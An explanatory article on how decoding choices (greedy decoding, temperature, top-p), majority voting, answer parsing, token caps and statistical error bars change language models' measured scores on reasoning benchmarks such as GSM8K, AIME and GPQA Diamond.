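# How greedy decoding, majority voting and multi-agent setups change the measured reasoning accuracy of language models

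## From a model to a benchmark score

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To run a model on a benchmark, an evaluator has to turn those probabilities into text, the text into answers, and the answers into a percentage. This requires choosing a prompt, a rule for picking tokens, a number of attempts per question, a way of combining the attempts, a limit on the number of tokens, and sometimes tools. Together these choices make up the configuration. Elicitation means choosing the configuration to bring out what a model can do.

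The same model can get very different scores under two configurations, even though its weights are unchanged. Following a single answer from generation to grading helps explain why.

### Choosing the tokens

For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

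Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the evaluator sets. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most likely token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. Lower temperatures concentrate more of the probability on that token.

At a temperature of 0 the formula divides by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it always produces the same text for a given prompt. At any higher temperature the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ from the first token onward.

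Most evaluators also cut off the tail of unlikely tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities and draws from the group. With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so the third is dropped and the first two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k sampling is cruder and keeps a fixed number of tokens. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five open reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, following the recommended settings for those models.

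When a model answers a reasoning question, most of the tokens it writes are its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer. The answer itself takes very few tokens. Researchers first got ordinary models to write a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of thought before it answers.

### Finding the answer and marking it

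A parser, often just a few search patterns, extracts one answer from the model's text. For arithmetic, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after "The answer is". A grader then compares the extracted answer with the key. For multiple-choice questions, it only has to match letters. For mathematics, it has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. For open answers, many evaluators use another language model to make the comparison, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis does in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each answer gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the benchmark score is the average.

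The parser, which extracts the final answer from each response, can greatly change the measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three parsers to score the same responses by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent. Requiring a number after a particular marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser rule, which looked for phrases like "final answer" and for equals signs, gave 54.59 percent because it picked up a line of intermediate arithmetic in some responses.

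Parsers can also change which model scores higher. Jo and colleagues tested several extraction rules on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With the best rule for each model, Qwen3-14B scored 83.8 percent and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 82.1. They then fed each response back to the model, with its reasoning mode off, and had it continue from the word "Answer:". With this method, Qwen3-32B scored higher, at 87.1 percent to Qwen3-14B's 85.0. When they labelled 300 disagreements by hand, the regenerated answer matched the label far more often than the extracted one did. The method requires an extra model call, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes contradicts the one stated explicitly in the response.

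Sometimes the parser finds no answer in a response. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often search patterns fail in this way across models and tests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, they found no answer in 25.2 percent of responses on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.1 percent on the much easier ARC Challenge. If the evaluator counts a missing answer as wrong, which is common, it marks a quarter of the GPQA responses wrong regardless of their content.

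A model may also run out of tokens before it gives an answer, because evaluators cap the length of its response. When Verma varied only that cap on a mathematics test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.08 percent at 8 tokens to 51.55 percent at 256 and 93.18 percent at 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2 percent of responses reached the cap. With the model's reasoning mode switched on, the chain of thought used up all 256 tokens and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

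Multiple-choice questions can be scored without generating text, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This works only if the letter is what the model would write next. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Verma measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy at between 75.20 and 77.20 percent under three set-ups. A fourth, which read the letter probabilities at the wrong place in a chat-formatted prompt, gave 21.10 percent, worse than guessing. The same kind of mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no standard correction exists. The order of examples in the prompt can also change the score. When five worked examples were reordered, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU varied from 35.8 to 69.8 percent, but this was a single test of five orderings on one model, too little to show how large the effect usually is.

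### A distribution over answers

Sample the same question a few hundred times and the chains of thought will differ, but the final answers will collect in a much smaller number of piles. The relative sizes of the piles estimate a probability distribution over final answers. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a chain of thought $r$ is a hidden variable that leads to an answer $a$, and summing over all the chains that end in the same place gives that answer's probability for question $q$:

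$$p_q(a) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

The differences between configurations come almost entirely from which property of $p_q$ each one depends on. Single-sample accuracy, also written pass@1, is the expected share of questions answered correctly with one sample each, which equals the average of $p_q$ at the correct answer. Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues named self-consistency, samples many chains and returns the most frequent final answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes. With enough samples, the result depends only on which answer has the highest probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For independent samples, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer.

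In a hypothetical benchmark of two questions, a model answers question 1 correctly with probability 0.40, and the three possible wrong answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. It answers question 2 correctly with probability 0.30, and the two possible wrong answers have probabilities 0.50 and 0.20.

| Procedure | Question 1 | Question 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.40 | 0.30 | 35% |
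| Majority vote, in the limit of many samples | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| pass@5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 88% |

On question 1 the correct answer is the most common one, so a large enough vote will select it even though the model is wrong more often than right. On question 2 the most common answer is wrong, and adding votes makes it more certain to win. The pass@5 figures are $1-0.6^5$ and $1-0.7^5$. Achieving that 88 percent in practice would require an oracle, meaning a selector that can recognise the correct answer among the five. An evaluator with the answer key can act as one, but a user with a real question usually has no oracle.

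The table omits greedy decoding because $p_q$ does not determine its result. Greedy decoding generates one chain per question, and that chain may end in any of the answers, even one that is rare among samples. Its score here could be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the winner of the vote converges to the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows, and benchmark accuracy converges to the share of questions where that answer is correct. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with a selector that can recognize the correct answer. Such a selector benefits from any probability the model gives the correct answer, whereas voting requires it to be the most probable answer.

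Real models show the same spread. Bay and Yearick analysed a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered each of 500 competition problems 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. A single sample was correct about 27 percent of the time. Majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45 percent, and for 88 percent of the problems at least one of the 256 answers was correct. On the median problem, the 256 answers amounted to only about thirteen distinct ones, by a count that gives rare answers little weight.

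Different ways of scoring still give different results for much stronger models, but the gap is smaller. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try. They scored 100 percent when at least one of four attempts within a family had to succeed, and averaged 85.8 percent when all four had to.

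The distribution $p_q$ depends on the model, prompt, temperature, token cap and parser. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes some of these dependencies explicit by defining pass@1 as a probability given the problem, the model and the decoding strategy. A configuration can therefore change a score in two ways. A new temperature or a longer token cap changes $p_q$. Drawing more samples and taking a majority vote leaves $p_q$ unchanged but scores the most common answer instead of a single sampled one.

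Parser errors can change the measured gain from voting. Suppose the parser in the two-question example misses a quarter of all responses at random, and a missing answer counts as wrong. The probabilities of the correct answers fall to 0.30 and 0.225, which lowers single-sample accuracy from 35 to 26 percent and pass@5 from 88 to 78 percent. The vote stays at 50 percent because each question's most likely answer is still the same. An evaluator using this parser would measure a 24-point gain from voting over a single sample, but 9 of those points would come from the parser's errors.

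### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from seven benchmarks. The sizes below are from Verma for GSM8K, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* for the next five and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* for FrontierMath. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Form of answer | State in late 2026 |
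|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 (test set) | Number | Saturated |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | Number or expression | Saturated |
| AIME | Yearly US mathematics contest | 30 (2025 edition) | Integer from 0 to 999 | Saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | Multiple choice, four options | Saturated |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 academic subjects | 12,000 | Multiple choice, ten options | Close to saturated |
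| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions across dozens of subjects | 2,500 | Multiple choice and short answer | Not saturated |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 338 | Python function that returns the answer | Hardest tier saturated |

The answer format affects which metrics are informative. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so five blind guesses include the right answer 76 percent of the time, and a high pass@5 is weak evidence of knowledge. Blind guessing almost never succeeds on AIME, where each question has a thousand possible answers.

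Saturation matters because no procedure can add more than the headroom, the distance between a score and 100 percent. Artificial Analysis puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, where experts with doctorates reach 65 percent. Voting could add at most 3.7 points to that score, about seven questions. A second testing firm has stopped running the test on new models, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. The research group Epoch AI judged in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that many classic text-only tests in science, mathematics and coding are also saturated. On MMLU-Pro, the best result in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* is 89.8 percent.

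GSM8K is no longer difficult even for small models. Verma measured 94.31 percent accuracy for Qwen3-14B. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42 percent of the benchmark's questions invalid. If that rate holds for the test set, Qwen3-14B must have matched the answer key on most of the invalid questions to score 94 percent. It is hard to say what the last few points on such a test measure.

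Humanity's Last Exam has the most headroom left. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* is 61.4 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. FrontierMath had far more headroom until recently. Epoch AI divides it into a base set of 295 problems and a much harder Tier 4 of 43. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. That is a pass@k type of result, pooled over many models and attempts, whereas the 98 percent is one model's score.

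## Greedy decoding and single sampled answers

Greedy decoding produces one answer per question and, in principle, the same score on every run. That answer is often the model's most probable one, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

### Where the greedy path leads

Suppose a response can open in three ways. The first opening has probability 0.40 and always leads to a wrong answer. The other two have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, and both always lead to the right answer. Greedy decoding takes the first opening because it is the most probable, so it is wrong on every run. A sampled response is right with probability 0.60. The right answer is therefore the most probable one, and a majority vote over enough samples would very likely return it.

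Greedy decoding fails here because it compares the openings one by one and never adds together those that end in the same place. It builds the text token by token, choosing at each step

$$y_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far. Finding the most probable answer means maximising $p_q(a)$, which sums over whole chains of thought.

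Greedy decoding can even miss the most probable single chain. Suppose the first opening has probability 0.40 and the second has 0.35. If the first splits evenly between two continuations, each full chain has probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the second has one continuation with probability 0.9, that chain has probability 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. Greedy decoding misses this chain because it selects the more probable opening before considering the continuations.

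With "right" and "wrong" swapped in the example, greedy decoding is right every time and a sampled response only 40 percent of the time. A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, so a greedy score can be higher or lower than single-sample accuracy, depending on the mix.

Temperature moves a score gradually between these two cases. Lowering it to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the opening is the only random choice, a sampled response to the original question is right 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 54 percent at 0.5, 38 percent at 0.2 and never at 0. For the swapped question, the same temperatures give 40, 46, 62 and 100 percent. A real chain of thought has hundreds or thousands of branching points, too many to work out by hand, so it takes experiments to find out whether greedy decoding helps or hurts on a given benchmark.

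### Chat models in 2024

In 2024 evaluators generally preferred greedy decoding for mathematics and code because they thought it made comparisons fairer. To measure how much the choice mattered, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, ran GPT-4-Turbo and several open chat models on seven benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and then many times with sampling. They drew 128 samples per question on GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of 164 programming problems), 32 on a corrected subset of MMLU, and 16 on the other four benchmarks. They set temperature and top-p to 1, so they sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities without excluding any tokens.

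| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampling average | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampling average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

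Greedy decoding scored higher in every row, by less than a point for GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K and by almost 27 points for Llama-3-8B on HumanEval. Sampling also lowered the GSM8K scores of very small models, from 63.1 percent to 36.5 for Qwen2-1.5B and from 31.7 to 14.3 for Qwen2-0.5B. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, greedy and sampled scores differed by less than three points for every model, and Llama-3-8B did better with sampling. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended and mostly easier requests, on which six of the seven models scored higher with sampling.

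The gap between greedy and sampled scores varies across models, so the choice of decoding method can change their ranking. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B came third with greedy decoding, nine points ahead of Yi-1.5-6B, but fifth with sampling, a point behind Yi-1.5-6B. Song and colleagues point to a similar reversal on Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests from users, where Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

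Song and colleagues also describe a GSM8K question that resembles the swapped tree. A boy signs up for ten karate classes for $60, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. He must attend at least six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B gave that answer with greedy decoding, but 89 percent of its 128 sampled answers were wrong, including 10, 1, 16 and 9. The benchmark gives the greedy answer full credit, and Song and colleagues count the question as one that greedy decoding solves, but the greedy chain of thought is wrong and reaches four by coincidence. It divides $60 by ten classes to get a price of $6 per class, then subtracts that 6 from the ten classes.

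Single sampled runs were no more reliable. Accuracy on GSM8K differed by 13.4 points between the best and worst of Llama-3-8B's 128 runs, and by 11.3 points for Qwen2-7B. An evaluator who sampled only once could have reported either extreme or any score in between.

### Small reasoning models in 2025

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The six with 1.5 billion parameters were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five versions of it that other groups had trained further. The other three had 7 billion. All nine were tested on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the 40 of AMC 2023 (an easier US contest) and MATH-500. Each score was single-sample accuracy, averaged over ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500. Each run used a different seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

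The first experiment varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. On all three tests, higher temperatures gave the best accuracy but also a wider spread between runs. Changing the temperature alone moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. The second experiment fixed the temperature at 0.8 and varied top-p from 0 to 1. Higher values generally raised accuracy, with shifts of up to 8 points and no added spread. Both experiments started from what amounts to greedy decoding, because a temperature of 0 or a top-p close to 0 selects only the most probable token. Accuracy tended to improve as the settings moved away from that point.

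Some of this variation is due to chance. Scores on AIME 2024 have a standard deviation of roughly 5 points from run to run, so averages of ten runs have one of about 1.6 points. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by 5 points even if temperature had no effect. A 15-point shift is well above that. The 8-point shift is the largest among 27 combinations of model and test, and it is harder to distinguish from chance.

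Across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. One question is worth 3.3 points on the first test and 2.5 on the second, so getting a few extra questions right by chance can produce differences this large. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds on tests this small.

Running the same model with the same settings on five computing clusters gave AIME 2024 scores that differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, even though each score was averaged over several seeds. Different chips and software libraries can round the same arithmetic differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one the model picks, and the chains of thought then diverge. Some of the difference may still be seed noise. Replacing one evaluation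 program with another left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B at 26.6 percent and lowered s1.1-7B from 22.2 to 17.7 percent, but these scores came from only three seeds.

Developers had not agreed on any of these settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list how the developers of 21 open reasoning models obtained their published AIME 2024 scores. Eleven scores used a temperature of 0.6, three used 0.7, one used 0.4 and five used greedy decoding, while one developer gave no setting. Developers averaged from 1 to 64 responses per question. Most capped responses at 32,768 tokens, but a few capped them at about 3,000. The two s1.1 models were scored at a temperature of 0 with 64 responses per question, which would be pointless if greedy decoding always gave the same text in practice.

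With so much noise, a new training method can look effective when it has no effect. To check for this, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the published models on one software stack, tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model.

| Model | What its developers did | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
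| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1-7B | Training on worked reasoning | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Training on worked reasoning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

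The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on contest mathematics from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In the re-evaluation, none of their three models was significantly better than the model it started from. FastCuRL and II-Thought gained modestly on AIME 2024, but much of that gain was missing on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older questions. Among the variants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 percent on MATH-500 to as much as 79.4 percent. Qwen's own instruction-following version scored 82.9 percent.

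Gains from training on chains of thought written by a larger model held up much better. OpenThinker-7B's 18-point gain on AIME 2024 reappeared on AIME 2025. The re-evaluation mainly removed published improvements that were small relative to the noise between runs.

Tuning the temperature for each model is fairer than forcing one setting on all of them, since a setting that suits one model can handicap another. But when an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on 30 questions and keeps the best result, that score is partly due to luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues limit this by asking evaluators to choose the settings once per model and then hold them fixed across tests.

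### Why the two results point in opposite directions

In 2024, greedy decoding beat sampling on mathematics for every chat model tested, but a year later its accuracy was near the low end of the range for small reasoning models. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain part of the reversal.

The simplest difference is that Song and colleagues left top-p at 1, so every token in the vocabulary could be sampled, including thousands of very unlikely ones. If the tokens that would ruin a solution have a combined probability of 0.001 at each step, a 200-token solution has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. A top-p of 0.9, which Hochlehnert and colleagues used in their temperature sweep, removes nearly all such tokens. This explanation fits the 2024 results, in which GPT-4-Turbo lost little on GSM8K and the smallest models lost a great deal. It also fits Song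 and colleagues' finding that raising Llama-3-8B's temperature to 1.5 left it hardly able to solve GSM8K or HumanEval problems, though it still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

This explanation is incomplete, because accuracy generally kept rising in the 2025 experiment as top-p approached 1. If each step had a 0.001 chance of producing a ruinous token, a chain of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly contain one. Reasoning models must therefore either give such tokens far less probability or recover after writing them. The models check and correct earlier steps in many of their chains, so recovery is plausible, but neither study measured it.

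Question difficulty also matters. Most of the chat models were right most of the time on GSM8K, and when a model is usually right, its most probable path usually leads to a correct answer. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter models answered roughly a third of the questions correctly. When the most probable path fails, greedy decoding gets no credit for the question, but sampling can still get credit by following a less probable path that succeeds, as in the original tree.

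A popular explanation is that long greedy chains get stuck in loops. Once a passage has appeared twice, the model tends to assign a higher probability to repeating it again, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. With no randomness to break the loop, the response continues until it reaches the token cap and earns no credit. Loops have much more room to develop in a chain of thought capped at 32,768 tokens than in a short GSM8K solution.

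Developers' advice supports the idea. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, which it has since marked as deprecated, Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The usual settings for open reasoning models also avoid greedy decoding. DeepSeek measured its distilled R1 models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Jo and colleagues followed the recommended settings for five open reasoning models, which were the same with a top-k of 20 added.

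There is less experimental evidence for the looping explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to the 32,768-token cap were almost always wrong, as the explanation predicts. But longer responses were also wrong more often when they finished well short of the cap, so length is associated with errors for other reasons too, such as question difficulty. They did not report how many responses looped at each temperature. A direct test would be to count the responses that reach the cap at a temperature of 0, exclude them, and check whether the rest still score worse than sampled responses to the same questions.

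In the same advice, Google describes Gemini 3's reasoning as optimised for the default temperature, which suggests another explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for sampled responses, so it directly improves performance under sampling and improves greedy decoding only as a by-product. Greedy accuracy could therefore lag even if the model never looped. Looping probably explains some of the loss, since Google warned its customers about it, but its share of the loss has not been measured.

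A repetition penalty, a common remedy for loops, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It can also lower accuracy on math word problems, whose solutions repeat the same numbers. When Song and colleagues tried several values on Llama-3-8B, GSM8K accuracy was highest with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition, and fell as the penalty grew.

### Models that no longer allow greedy decoding

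Many of the strongest models no longer let users choose between greedy decoding and sampling. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 models could count identical items, and requested a temperature of 0 from all of them. Thirty-three models, about a sixth of the total, offered no control over temperature. Twenty-seven of these were OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, whose interface rejects the setting. Five were Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and one was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these six reject the setting, and others accept it but silently ignore it. Dai and Fan kept all 33 in their results because leaving out OpenAI's reasoning models alone would have removed much of the frontier.

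The same restriction applies to newer models. OpenAI's current documentation, *Using GPT-6*, instructs programmers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so evaluators can never set their temperature. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept sampling settings only when reasoning is switched off. Token probabilities are also unavailable when a model reasons, so evaluators cannot score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the option letters.

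Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and notes that some values return an error. Google appears to be moving in the same direction. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's documentation shows that code that sets any of these parameters needs to be migrated, even if the rest of the request is unchanged.

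Whether an unsupported temperature setting causes an error or is silently ignored can depend on the route a request takes. Dai and Fan list Claude Sonnet 5 among the models that reject a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the setting will be ignored for this model. An evaluator who requests a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter gets a response sampled at settings Anthropic has chosen and, without an error message, could report it as greedy in good faith.

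Greedy decoding is still available mainly in open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves, and in some older closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most recent Anthropic model in the catalogue that still let users set the temperature to 0. Even at that setting, Dai and Fan found that its repeated runs agreed with one another no more often than those of models with locked settings, so a temperature of 0 on a developer's servers does not ensure identical answers.

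When a model's temperature is locked, every published score comes from answers sampled at a temperature the evaluator did not choose and may not know. The evaluator can still run the benchmark several times and average the results. The main setting the evaluator can still change is the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default level varies between models from the same company. Anthropic sets the default to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and to high for Claude Fable 5.2, so an evaluator who leaves the setting out of both requests compares the two models at different effort levels.

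## Separating a real difference from chance

When one configuration scores 56 percent and another 60, the gap may reflect a real difference between them, or it may come from the random choice of tokens or of test questions. Standard statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### The error in one score

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions and the evaluator samples $k$ answers to each. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a sampled answer to question $i$ is correct. Each answer earns 1 or 0, so the average mark on that question has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/k$ around $p_i$. The questions also differ in difficulty, so $p_i$ itself varies. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the law of total variance says to add these two kinds of variation. Averaging over $n$ questions then divides the sum by $n$:

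$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average over the pool. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition. Drawing more samples per question shrinks the right-hand term, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. The left-hand term comes from the random choice of questions and shrinks only when the test has more of them.

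With one sample per question, the two variance terms add up to $m(1-m)/n$, where $m$ is the average accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. For 30 questions answered right half the time, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30} = 0.091$, or about 9 points. A 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 32 to 68 percent.

How much extra samples help depends on how difficulty is spread. Miller works an example in which the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is 1/12 and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1/6. On a 30-question test, that gives these standard errors:

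| Samples per question | Sampling luck only | Sampling and question luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.3 |

The middle column is enough for a claim about only these 30 questions, but a claim about mathematical ability needs the right-hand column. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluators who use the spread between reruns as their only error bar, because rerunning the same questions cannot show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen.

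Treating 30 questions with 64 samples each as 1,920 independent questions is a worse mistake, because it would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 5.4. Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem either. If it always gives the same answer, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and the sampling term vanishes, but the question term grows to $m(1-m)/n$. The total is the same as for a single sampled answer at the same accuracy. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the question term, from 1/12 to 1/4 before dividing by $n$. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The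 question term made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.2 and the sampling term did at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Majority voting gives one right-or-wrong result per question, however many samples go into the vote. If a vote over 64 samples gets half of 30 questions right, that score has a standard error of 9 percentage points as an estimate of accuracy on the wider pool of questions.

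### Comparing configurations on the same questions

The difference between two independent scores has a variance equal to the sum of theirs. When both configurations answer the same questions, the evaluator can do better by taking the difference on each question and averaging those differences:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Questions that are hard for one configuration are usually hard for the other, especially when both use the same model. The covariance between their scores is then positive, so much of the chance variation from the choice of questions cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

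According to Wang, when two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, their scores must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant at the 5 percent level. That figure is for an unpaired comparison, which ignores that both models answered the same problems. A paired comparison requires a gap of 8 points, or between 2 and 4 if the evaluator also averages over many samples per problem.

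For two configurations that each give one answer per question, the usual tool is McNemar's test. It ignores every question that both got right or both got wrong. If the configurations are equally accurate, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin. With $b$ questions that only the first got right and $c$ that only the second did, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

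and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. When $b+c$ is small, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

Suppose greedy decoding gets 400 of 500 questions right and majority voting gets 415. On 35 questions, only one method is right, with voting right on 25 and greedy decoding on 10. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 0.017, so the 3-point gain is probably real. An unpaired comparison of 80 and 83 percent would give a probability of 0.22 and fail to detect the gain. On a 30-question test, voting would lead by 13 points if it alone were right on six questions and greedy decoding alone on two, but equally accurate methods would produce a split at least that uneven 29 percent of the time.

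McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question from each configuration. An evaluator with several samples per question should average them first and then compute the standard error of the paired differences. By Miller's formulas, a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points with one sample per question from each configuration, or about 7 points with ten. This assumes that difficulty is evenly spread and that the two configurations' true accuracies on each question have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because he puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9, where his assumptions give 1/12.) Many of the gains that developers report for new decoding methods are smaller than that.

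### The best of several configurations

All of this assumes that the evaluator chose the two configurations before seeing their scores. Suppose instead that an evaluator tries ten equally accurate configurations and reports the highest score. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points, the expected maximum of the ten errors is 1.54 standard errors, so the reported score is about 4.6 points too high on average. The bias is 1.7 points for two configurations, 3.5 for five and 5.6 for twenty.

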